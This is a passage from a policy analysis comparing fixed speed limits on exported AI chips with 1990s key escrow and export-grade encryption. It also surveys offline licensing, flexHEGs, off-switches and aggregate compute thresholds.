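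Escrow also gives a system a new entry point that the user cannot control and is not supposed to notice. For about ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. They activated wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had built into Vodafone Greece's telephone switch for lawful use. The phone company hadn't bought those functions, so it lacked the auditing tools that went with them. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA tested switches with mandatory wiretapping features, it found security problems in every one.

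A fixed limit has no function that anyone could activate. It does not respond to commands, send reports or access the owner's data. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) compared exceptional access to a requirement that people on the ground be able to take control of any aeroplane. A fixed limit is more like fitting the plane with a smaller engine.

The more technical objections from 2015 do not apply to a fixed limit, for the same reason. Many internet services now use forward secrecy, which means they create a new key for each exchange and delete it immediately afterwards. Someone who later breaks into the service cannot decrypt old messages, because the keys no longer exist. Escrow requires somebody to keep a way of recovering them. Another objection was that some modern encryption uses the same key to hide a message and to prove who sent it, so an escrow agent with that key could forge messages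 as well as read them. The speed of a chip does not affect either problem, and the owner of an H20 can encrypt data however they like.

A failed limit also harms a different party from a failed escrow system. If escrow fails, criminals or foreign governments may read the users' messages. If a fixed limit fails, the owner gets a faster chip, and the loss falls on the US government. Buyers therefore have no security reason to worry about how well the limit works. But they also have no reason to protect it, which is a disadvantage for the government, and would be pleased if someone broke it. Key owners, by contrast, normally want to keep intruders away from their own data, and the 1998 edition calls their vigilance the "first line of defense" against misuse of a recovery system.

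### Complexity, abuse and conflicting governments

It was estimated in 1998 that a full escrow system would have to handle thousands of encryption products, more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and an expected 100 million internet users by 2000. For every request, a recovery centre would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right user and data, recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone knew how to build such a system. Most existing proposals, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses after their designers first implemented them.

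A limit on speed is much simpler than key escrow, because the maker meets the requirement once, before the sale. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) accepts that simple requirements can have simple solutions, and gives a door lock as an example. A fixed limit seems to be a simple requirement of this kind.

Most of the complexity is in the regulations instead, such as the two-tier test of October 2023. Errors in these rules can be serious, but they don't make the buyers' own systems less secure, as errors in escrow software can. For example, the poor test that BIS chose in 2022 let China buy two chips that BIS had not wanted it to have.

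A simple restriction with no escrow key can still do harm. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) attributes some then-recent flaws in web security to old export rules on cryptography, and the export-grade encryption sold under those rules needed no escrow agent.

Any scheme that gives employees access to other people's secrets risks abuse by insiders. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and business leaders, probably for money. Whole institutions might also abuse their access. A national police force, for example, might use it to help companies from its own country.

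With a fixed limit, nobody at Nvidia or BIS can read a customer's data or slow down a particular customer's chips, even if bribed. A corrupt employee could still cheat before the sale, for example by labeling full-speed chips as the export variant. Independent testing like the testing BIS introduced for H200 exports in January 2026 would help catch this. The victim would again be the US government, since the buyer would get faster chips than the rules allowed.

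Governments have more room for abuse, because they decide what the limit is and who may buy. When the US government stopped H20 exports in 2025 and then agreed to allow them for a share of the revenue, officials had considerable power over Nvidia and its customers, but none over H20s already running in Chinese data centres. This part of the objection still holds, but it applies to export licensing in general, since officials would have the same discretion if every chip ran at full speed.

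"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that conflicts between countries might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. If a British company makes a messaging app that people in China use, it might have to give access to the police in both countries. Each government may want access for itself but not for the other, and someone would have to decide which governments to trust with it. Travellers add to the problem by carrying phones built to one country's rules into another.

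Fixed limits mostly avoid the problem of sharing access among governments because they have no key. If two governments set different maximum speeds on the same measure, a chip below the lower one satisfies both. But the buyer's government can still stop a sale by refusing the chip, as China largely did with the H20 and the H200, and it can do so whether or not the chip has a key.

### Cost and foreign trust

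Most of the cost of escrow would have come from running it. Abelson and colleagues expected recovery centres to need highly trusted staff at all hours, and governments to need new agencies to certify and audit them. Users would have to choose an escrow agent and keep track of it for years, in case it relaxed its security, went bankrupt or came under a competitor's control. They thought a global system might cost many billions of dollars. Everyone who used encryption would pay part of this, including the vast majority whom no investigator would ever want to monitor.

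A fixed limit costs nothing to operate after the sale, and it can be fairly cheap to design if the maker disables parts of an existing chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Nvidia avoided most of that expense with the H20 by reusing the H100's die.

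The main drawback is that the buyer of an H20 gets a large, expensive chip that does much less than it could. Makers also risk being left with stock they can't sell elsewhere if the rules change, as Nvidia was in 2025. The objection about cost therefore still applies in a different form, since the expense falls on one manufacturer and its customers in restricted countries rather than on everyone, as it would have under escrow.

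Trust is harder to assess, because people distrust technology for several reasons. In 2015 the authors asked whether French and German organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data when they could choose local alternatives. CSIS describes a similar reaction to Clipper in the 1990s, when European and Asian companies advertised their products' privacy and independence from Washington. As a recent parallel, it cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or withdrawn from purchases of the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about American control through the plane's software.

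A fixed limit gives buyers no reason for either concern if they believe the chip has no other controls. That condition matters, because in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, even though the chip's published limits involve no remote control. CSIS presents the dispute as an example of the backlash against embedded security features, but it seems more like a backlash against suspected features, since Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

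Buyers may also distrust the supplier's government even if they trust the chip, and removing the key does not address that distrust. A Chinese company could be certain that the H20 contains nothing harmful and still prefer a domestic supplier, because the US government has restricted the speed of the chips it can buy and could stop the next delivery.

### The argument in full

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument that fixed limits are preferable because they have no key. Several writers have made points similar to parts of that argument, usually in support of other conclusions.

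Castro (2024) comes closest to this view in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, which discusses two proposals from RAND, an American research institute. In one, called offline licensing, a chip stops after a certain number of calculations until its owner obtains a new licence. The other, called fixed set, limits communication between chips, either by restricting a chip to a group of approved partners or by keeping the rate below a maximum. Castro considers fixed set "a much narrower intervention and significantly less controversial". The version with a maximum rate closely resembles the limit on the A800, but the version with approved partners might need keys to identify them. Castro offers this view limited support at best, since he recommends that policymakers reject both proposals and considers export controls on AI chips a dubious policy.

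Ansari distinguishes remote disablement from controls that operate once, at the point of sale. He thinks the main problem with remote disablement is political, because whoever can switch off other countries' chips has leverage that many governments will refuse to accept. Ansari does not recommend fixed limits, but his objection doesn't apply to them.

Nvidia's position also depends on the distinction. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, published NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* soon after the Chinese summons, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. He uses Clipper as his main historical example and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control to the customer's parking brake. Nvidia had been selling deliberately limited chips for almost three years by then, so it evidently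 saw no contradiction. But some of Reber's criticisms also describe fixed limits. One of his headings condemns all "hard-coded, single-point controls", and he criticises kill switches as permanent and beyond the user's control. A fixed limit is also hard-coded, permanent and beyond the user's control. His explanation makes it fairly clear that he means remote shutdown and secret access, but critics of fixed limits could quote the heading against the company. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the distinction, because it earns money from limited chips and could lose customers over kill switches.

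The rest of the argument is a reconstruction from these partial statements and from the way the chips work. A government that restricts a technology should prefer a restriction that it can announce openly, that treats all buyers alike, and that leaves nobody in control of the product afterwards. Escrow does badly on each count, since investigators use it secretly, against people they select, for as long as the product exists. A fixed limit does much better, because BIS publishes the threshold, every H20 has the same maximum speed, and the seller cannot use the limit to pressure a customer later. The limit gives American officials no power over the chip after the sale, so buyers do not have to trust them to use such a power responsibly.

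In practice, the limits have been slightly less open and equal than this suggests. BIS publishes its thresholds, and a buyer can measure a chip's speed, but the April 2025 restriction on the H20 first became public through a company filing. Chinese buyers of the H20 all get the same chip, but American buyers can get an H100. The 2026 H200 policy involves much more discretion, but it does not depend on a fixed limit.

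The lack of control after the sale is the most convincing part of the argument, but it also has the clearest drawback. Ansari observes that export controls rely on abilities they do not provide, including checking who uses a chip after the sale, detecting whether someone has moved it to another country, and preventing buyers from combining slower chips. A chip with a key could help with some of this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes periodically renewed licences that would let a manufacturer or regulator block a smuggled chip, and argues that they would not require an insecure back door. With a fixed limit, the government cannot correct its mistakes on chips it has already allowed to be exported. For example, BIS could stop sales of the H800 in 2023, but it could do nothing about those already in China.

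Even if the argument is entirely right, it shows only that fixed limits avoid one class of security risk, the theft or misuse of a secret that gives outsiders access to a system. That is a real advantage over escrow for buyers, but it is not evidence that the limits slow anyone down. The 1998 edition considered only the risks and costs of key recovery and explicitly set aside whether it would help law enforcement, so a restriction can avoid every danger in that critique and still be ineffective.

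Much of the criticism of AI export controls is about whether they will work, a question the escrow debate left out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but mainly because progress in AI no longer depends as heavily on the best hardware. Castro expects them to fail because China already has a stock of chips and is developing its own supply, and neither prediction depends on whether the chips contain a key.

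## The view that a fixed limit repeats export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the US government tried to preserve its ability to read encrypted data through key escrow and by limiting the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Because of the export limits, some companies made two versions of a product, a strong one for North America and a weaker one for everyone else. The weaker version, called export-grade encryption, normally had no escrow agent and no spare key. The maker built it to stay within a numerical limit in an export rule, much as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20.

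Anyone who defends fixed limits because they have no key therefore has to address export-grade encryption, which is a closer precedent than Clipper and ended badly. In 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped most of its limits on exported encryption, researchers found that export-grade encryption was still putting web users at risk, including those in the United States.

### Forty-bit keys

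In the mid-1990s strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, and a company generally needed government approval for each sale abroad. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, products with 40-bit keys could usually move to the Commerce Department's list, which had lighter rules. Like entry 3A090, the threshold gave companies that wanted foreign customers a strong reason to make a worse product, without requiring them to.

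An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an attacker who knows of no flaw in the encryption can still try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The strong versions of web browsers used 128-bit keys, so cutting the key to 40 bits made the search 2⁸⁸ times shorter, a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶.

Searching 40 bits soon became practical for people without a government's resources. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days, mostly on about 120 ordinary workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent about $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit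 key in 56 hours. It tested roughly 90 billion keys per second. At that rate, a complete search would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The machine could attack only one type of encryption, so the times are a rough guide for other types.

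Web connections also used a second kind of key, called an RSA key, to agree on the first key safely. The export rules limited RSA keys to 512 bits. A key of that kind is weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker doesn't have to try keys one by one. The attacker only has to find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key, which is far quicker, so the halving rule does not apply. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) estimates that this takes less than one year on a single processor core for a 512-bit key, and about 1.1 million years for a 1,024-bit key. Researchers first broke a 512-bit key this way in 1999 (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, *A Messy State of the Union*, 2017).

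The government raised the limit slowly. In 1996 the Research Council had advised it to make 56-bit products easy to export and to raise the threshold as technology improved, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. For a while, officials allowed 56-bit exports mainly by companies that promised to add key recovery. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would drop the limits on key length for most commercial products, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

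### What was left in 2015

Both ends of a web connection have to use the same encryption. In the 1990s, a customer in Paris might have the export version of a browser while a shop's server in California had the strong version. Ed Felten explains in Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) that the designers of SSL, the protocol for secure web connections, therefore included an export mode that either side could request. American servers with strong encryption had to support the weak encryption too in order to serve foreign customers.

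The export mode remained in use after the rule that had made it necessary was gone. Later versions of the protocol dropped it and browsers stopped asking for it, but widely used software libraries still contained the code, and many servers still accepted it. In March 2015 a group led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French research institute INRIA announced the FREAK attack. Someone who controlled the network between a browser and a server could force the connection into export mode, even though the browser had asked for strong encryption, then break the 512-bit key and read or change the traffic. Schneier (2015), in *FREAK*, quotes a press estimate that breaking the key took about seven hours.

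Two months later Adrian and colleagues published a related attack, Logjam, on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing keys that also had a 512-bit export mode. Logjam used a flaw in the protocol itself, rather than the programming errors in browsers that FREAK depended on. It was also much faster, because most of the affected servers shared one of two prime numbers. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

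Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that still accepted the RSA export mode. The table sets their results beside the Logjam figures, which come from scans in March 2015:

| Secure web servers | Exposed to FREAK, 3 March | Exposed to FREAK, about a week later | Exposed to Logjam |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
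| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | – |

The sharp fall in the first row probably means that a few large operators fixed many servers at once. Popular sites improved much less. On 10 March the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were listed as still accepting the export mode.

These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have used, not counts of attacks. The attacker needed a position on the network, and for FREAK the victim also needed a faulty browser, though these included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android. But the exposure was serious. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes an online election in Australia that began less than two weeks after FREAK was announced. The voting site loaded code from an outside server that still accepted export-grade keys, so an attacker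 could have used that server to tamper with votes.

Some of the weak settings were added after the government relaxed the rules in 2000. The more common of the two shared numbers entered Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, and by 2015 about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates used it. The programmers presumably wanted to stay compatible with old browsers, and nobody had a strong reason to remove the export mode.

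The share of affected servers fell after 2015, but not to zero. David Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found that roughly a quarter of the sites with the lowest grade accepted export ciphers. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists export ciphers among weaknesses to check for.

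Felten took FREAK as an example of what can go wrong when a government asks for weaknesses in security systems. Adrian and colleagues similarly concluded that the extra complexity of the export modes had left software vulnerable for decades. Programmers also made errors, but without the export modes those errors would not have given an attacker a 512-bit key to break.

### The export edition of Lotus Notes

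Lotus, an American company, found a way to sell encryption with keys longer than 40 bits abroad by giving part of each key to the US government. It made Notes, a program for email and shared documents, in a North American and an International Edition. Kaufman posted the company's explanation of the new International Edition to a mailing list in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996).

For each message, the program chose a random 64-bit key. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the message. An ordinary eavesdropper had to search all 64 bits. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and search only the other 40, which took about 17 million (2²⁴) times less work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine would take six and a half years to search 64 bits and twelve seconds to search 40.

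Users could not easily remove the attachment, because the receiving program refused to decrypt a message unless the attachment was present and correct. To get around this, a user would have had to alter the software at both ends. Lotus used this scheme to comply with the export rules while continuing to oppose them. According to the press article *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), the NSA had failed to persuade manufacturers to adopt Clipper or other forms of escrow.

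The Notes scheme falls between a fixed limit and key escrow. As with a fixed limit, Lotus set the weakness before the sale, every buyer of the International Edition got the same one, and no escrow agent had to handle requests. But the scheme depended on a single secret that somebody had to guard for years. A later Lotus explanation, which Cordian (1998) quoted on the same list, named the NSA as the holder of the private key. A thief who copied that key could have treated every message from the International Edition as if it had a 40-bit key. The thief would still have had to search for each message's key separately, so the theft would have done less damage than stealing an escrow agent's full keys.

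Lotus needed the secret because it wanted encryption that was weak against one party and strong against everyone else. The ordinary 40-bit products had no secret, and anyone with enough computers could break them. A limit on a chip's speed does not have this problem, because the US government benefits from the H20 being slow for every user.

### Where the comparison holds

In both cases, the export rule led companies to maintain two product lines. Kaufman wrote that making the two editions of Notes work together "came at no small cost". International users of Notes had separate RSA keys for secrecy and for proving identity, because the rules limited only the keys used for secrecy. Nvidia similarly weakened only what the rule measured when it slowed the H800's link and left its computing power alone.

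Technology also overtook both thresholds, which made them harsher for the buyer over time. A 40-bit product offered some protection in 1990 and almost none by 1998, although neither the product nor the rule had changed. An export chip likewise falls further behind newer chips, even though it doesn't get slower. The 2022 threshold was just below the score of Nvidia's A100, while the B200's score is more than seven times the threshold. The government eventually loosened its position in both cases, dropping the general limits on key length and agreeing to consider sales of the H200.

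The commercial part of the comparison comes mainly from James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he argues that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption limits ended, and that chip controls will likewise strengthen China's own industry. He made much the same case in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. Neither article gives sales figures for encryption, so the argument rests on the judgement of one experienced official.

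Others make the lost-sales argument about chips alone. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) warns that cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market will damage the economy and national security. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) also objects to shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market, but it relies partly on the claim that AI progress had levelled off, a claim that results later in 2026 overturned.

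The argument about lost sales is stronger against a ban than against a fixed limit, because companies can keep selling a limited product. Nvidia still earned billions of dollars in China from the H20. Sellers lose sales under a limit only when the product becomes so poor, or its supply so uncertain, that buyers go elsewhere.

Rivals also need much longer to replace a chip than an encryption program. Strong encryption methods were public in the 1990s, so a small foreign company could write a competing product, while a competitor to Nvidia needs advanced factories. Lewis accepts part of this distinction, since he credits controls on chipmaking equipment with setting China back by years and recommends selling China the chips but not the means to make them. But the damage from chip limits may be harder to undo. Lewis says American software companies recovered quickly once the encryption limits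 ended, whereas satellite makers permanently lost part of their market after similar controls led Europe to build its own suppliers. Chip manufacturing looks more like the satellite case because it requires large fixed investments.

### Where the comparison fails

Export-grade encryption became notorious because its short keys exposed the buyer's data to anyone with enough computing power to search for the key. A fixed performance limit does not cause this harm, because it slows a chip's calculations without exposing anyone's data.

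The weakness in export-grade encryption also affected people who had bought the strong version. Encryption protects an exchange between two parties, so the party with weaker encryption limits the protection for both. When an American with the North American Edition of Notes wrote to a colleague with the International Edition, their message also included the 24 bits of the key meant for the government. In 2015, the export mode exposed people whose browsers would never have asked for it.

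A limited chip cannot weaken an unrestricted one in this way. An H20 in Shenzhen has no effect on the speed of an H100 in Oregon, and nobody on the network can make the H100 run like an H20 by claiming to be an old customer. If an operator links fast and slow chips in one training run, the slow ones may hold up the rest, but the operator can remove them.

A fixed chip limit should also cause less trouble than export-grade encryption once it is no longer needed. Old code is easy to copy, so the export mode kept appearing on new servers long after customers stopped needing it. Disabled circuits stay on the chips that have them, and those chips eventually wear out. If Nvidia enforced a limit through firmware shared by all versions of a chip, some unwanted code could end up on full-speed chips. A bug in the limit would most likely slow the owner's computer, although any extra firmware code carries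 some security risk.

Defenders of the chip rule can also reply that it is meant to slow buyers down. Chatham House describes the aim of US policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to develop its own. Weak encryption, by contrast, failed to protect the buyer's data, which is the purpose of encryption.

Weakness was the purpose of the encryption rule too, so this reply needs some care. Adrian and colleagues write that the government intended the 512-bit keys to be breakable only by the NSA. But as criminals and foreign governments got better computers, the 40-bit and 512-bit limits let them read the same messages, which made Americans whom the NSA was supposed to protect less secure. A limit on chip performance differs in this respect, because criminals gain nothing when a Chinese company's chips are slow.

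The encryption limits may have achieved their purpose for a time. Kaufman, whose company opposed them, conceded in 1996 that they had succeeded by one important measure, since "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged" and most communication was still unencrypted. Other causes, such as the small size of the early web, may have contributed. Still, an opponent's admission is fairly good evidence that a crude limit without a key can delay a technology for some years. It also weakens the argument that export-grade encryption proves such limits are futile.

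But the reply supports a chip limit only if the limit really slows the buyer's work. For training, the reply applies better to the H20, which has much lower computing power, than to the A800 and H800, which passed a test that BIS itself soon found inadequate.

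## The view that fixed limits should give way to other controls

A fixed limit treats every buyer alike and can't be corrected after the sale, so even people who accept that it leaves the buyer's data safe may think it is the wrong tool. Some researchers want chips with limits that a regulator can adjust later. Others would restrict the total computing power a customer uses instead of the speed of each chip. Chip makers and the Trump administration want fewer limits.

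### Offline licensing

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the two mechanisms that Castro criticised, offline licensing and the fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides offline licensing into three parts: a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. According to Ansari, the chip in RAND's version falls back to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 without a licence would have a TPP of about 158, a fifteenth of the H20's.

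Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. The regulator signs licences with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot forge one. The process works like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID, a unique number that should be very hard to alter.
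2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small signed file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock ticks.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the device ID matches and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with every tick, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence.

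The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents them from using the same licence forever. The scheme is "offline" because the owner can carry the file to the chip, which needs no internet connection.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ ticks, or about eight days on an A100. Shorter licences give the regulator more control, but the chip needs secure memory to record each one. Petrie thinks the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip could record 100 licences over five years, each would have to last at least 18 days. A regulator that discovered a smuggled chip would have to wait until the chip's current licence and any others the smuggler had saved ran out.

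Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, and Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready within a year. A version built into the hardware, which would be harder to tamper with, would take two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that hardware off-switches still needed research and development.

### Fixed sets and flexible guarantees

In a fixed set, the maker groups chips into a pod. The chips exchange data quickly within the pod but very slowly with anything outside it, so a buyer can run models or train small ones but has difficulty combining pods into a large cluster. Ansari traces one version to a BIS request for comment, which suggested a limit of 1 GB/s outside the pod. Sending 80 gigabytes between two chips takes 0.4 seconds on the A800 and would take at least 80 seconds at that rate.

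Confining chips to a set pod is close to a fixed limit, since nobody should be able to enlarge the pod later. But the chips have to authenticate each other, so each needs an identity that the owner cannot copy. Chips in large clusters also fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken ones as an unsolved problem. The pod shrinks with every failure unless someone can authorise replacements, and if the maker can, it holds a key to the pod's membership.

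O'Gara and colleagues also describe an openly adjustable version. Each chip has a cap on how many other chips it can connect to, and only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. The chips check the cap periodically and cut connections if the trusted body has lowered it.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, go much further. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody be able to bypass the mechanism without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". The second requirement is the opposite of a fixed limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published a full proposal a month later.

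In the design Ansari describes, a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations, check licences and keep records of a training run. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets or blows fuses that disable the chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this monitoring would slow the chip down.

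Petrie later proposed spreading the control across the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks, each able to stop a piece of essential circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks. But Ansari notes that the design wires the regulator's public key permanently into the chip. If the private key leaked, the regulator could not switch chips already sold to a new key unless the designer had included spare keys.

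*Resourced Authority* (2026) combines a signed licence, which sets an adjustable limit, with a fixed maximum built into the hardware. Whoever holds the key can relax the adjustable limit only up to that maximum.

### The return of the key holder

All these mechanisms need chips that can prove their identity, and most need signed permissions and someone to hold the signing key. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds that key as the real governing authority. Its candidates are a group of representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent, the same role that Clipper's critics objected to.

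Controls that depend on a key face the objection that the key can be stolen. Petrie warns that a chip owner who obtained the regulator's private key could write valid licences. The manufacturer's firmware key would be just as useful, and an attacker could steal it or get an employee to approve altered firmware.

A thief with an escrow key can read other people's data, but a stolen licensing key lets the thief run chips without permission, which hurts the regulator and not other owners. The main danger to owners comes from the legitimate key holder, who can shut down their chips by withholding licences, a power Clipper's escrow agents did not have over anyone's telephone. Offline licensing therefore threatens privacy less than escrow did but gives the authorities more control. FlexHEGs could also threaten privacy, because the guarantee processor handles everything that enters or leaves the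 chip.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss Clipper themselves and expect the public to be sceptical of anything that resembles it. They also accept that a body with the power to interrupt AI work would attract attackers, even if it never misused that power.

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, compares the mechanisms to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films. In both cases the designer has to protect the device from its owner. A chip's owner might be a government with a large budget and thousands of chips to experiment on, so Rohlf thinks the mechanism would have to be "near perfect". A single software flaw shared by every chip would make all of them easy to bypass.

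### Shared control, open designs and narrow functions

One answer proponents give to these objections is to divide the key. Petrie suggests that chips could accept a licence only if, for example, two thirds of the approved regulators had signed it. A thief would then have to steal several keys, and no government could issue licences alone. But a group of more than a third of the regulators could still block licences, and Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory as an open problem for shared schemes. Chip owners would therefore be protected from a single hostile government but still depend on the regulators as a group.

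Another answer is to publish the design so that buyers can see what the mechanism does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to existing open-source security projects but concede that publication may not be enough, since people have suspected the NSA of hiding weaknesses in two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. For countries that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest a device with two guarantee processors, one made by each side. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be of little use.

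Buyers would also need evidence that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors at every plant and extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10%. This is a serious attempt to earn trust, but it requires an international inspection body, and the critics of escrow doubted that anyone could run something that complicated securely.

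Proponents would also keep the functions narrow. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming chips and monitor only large AI systems. They prefer that chips apply agreed rules locally, so that no data about the owner's work has to be sent elsewhere. This answers the privacy objection well for a simple licence that only switches a chip on or off, but less well for flexHEGs, because a mechanism that can accept new rules can also accept intrusive ones. The proposed safeguard is again shared control, under which chips would reject any update that several countries had not approved.

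Some proposals would use export rules to give manufacturers a commercial reason to build other controls into their chips. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would similarly apply stricter rules only to less secure chips. Under either proposal, manufacturers could sell chips with these features to customers they could not otherwise supply.

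Congress has concentrated on the narrower function of checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. CSIS notes that the draft applies to data-centre chips and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. If the check uses signals from the chip, the chip still needs a private key to prove its identity, but nobody needs the power to switch it off.

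### Limits on total computing power

A per-chip threshold applies regardless of how many chips a buyer has, although developers train large models on thousands at once. An aggregate threshold applies to the buyer's total, with each chip counted in proportion to its performance, so a manufacturer gains less by designing a chip just below a performance limit.

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also allow a "covered chip cluster" only in monitored facilities.

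A cluster is covered if its computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s, a total TPP of 253,184. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work on a task together. The November 2026 rule on remote access also uses total TPP, but its threshold is 47 times as high.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At their theoretical peak, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16 bits. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, and real training is slower. An unmonitored owner could therefore train a small model, but a banned run would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected.

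*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argued that an aggregate threshold should cover memory as well as computing power. Under the definition it criticised, which counted only computing power, 50 A100s would stay just below the threshold. They would hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s, and so could work with much larger models. The paper recommended a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, which the draft treaty now contains. This reduces the number of A100s that can go unmonitored from 50 to 16.

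The US government had tried aggregate thresholds before the November rule. A 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. Ansari gives the network threshold as 100 gigabits per second, while *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives 300, which appears to come from the reporting rule that BIS later proposed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

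BIS then drafted a worldwide licensing system based on purchase size. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises press reports about the draft. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had the lightest treatment, and larger buyers would have needed prior approval. For purchases above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to invest in American AI. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, after a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's views.

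### What the regulator has to know

The withdrawn draft shows how much information such a system can require. According to Fudan University, applicants would have had to disclose a data centre's purpose, its business model, the customers renting its chips, and the architecture of their models. American officials might also have inspected servers and operating logs. The Fudan writers argue that data centres in other countries would have become something like American enclaves. They are hardly neutral, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official who saw some merit in the draft, also thought it too broad and worried that Washington would use it as leverage over allies.

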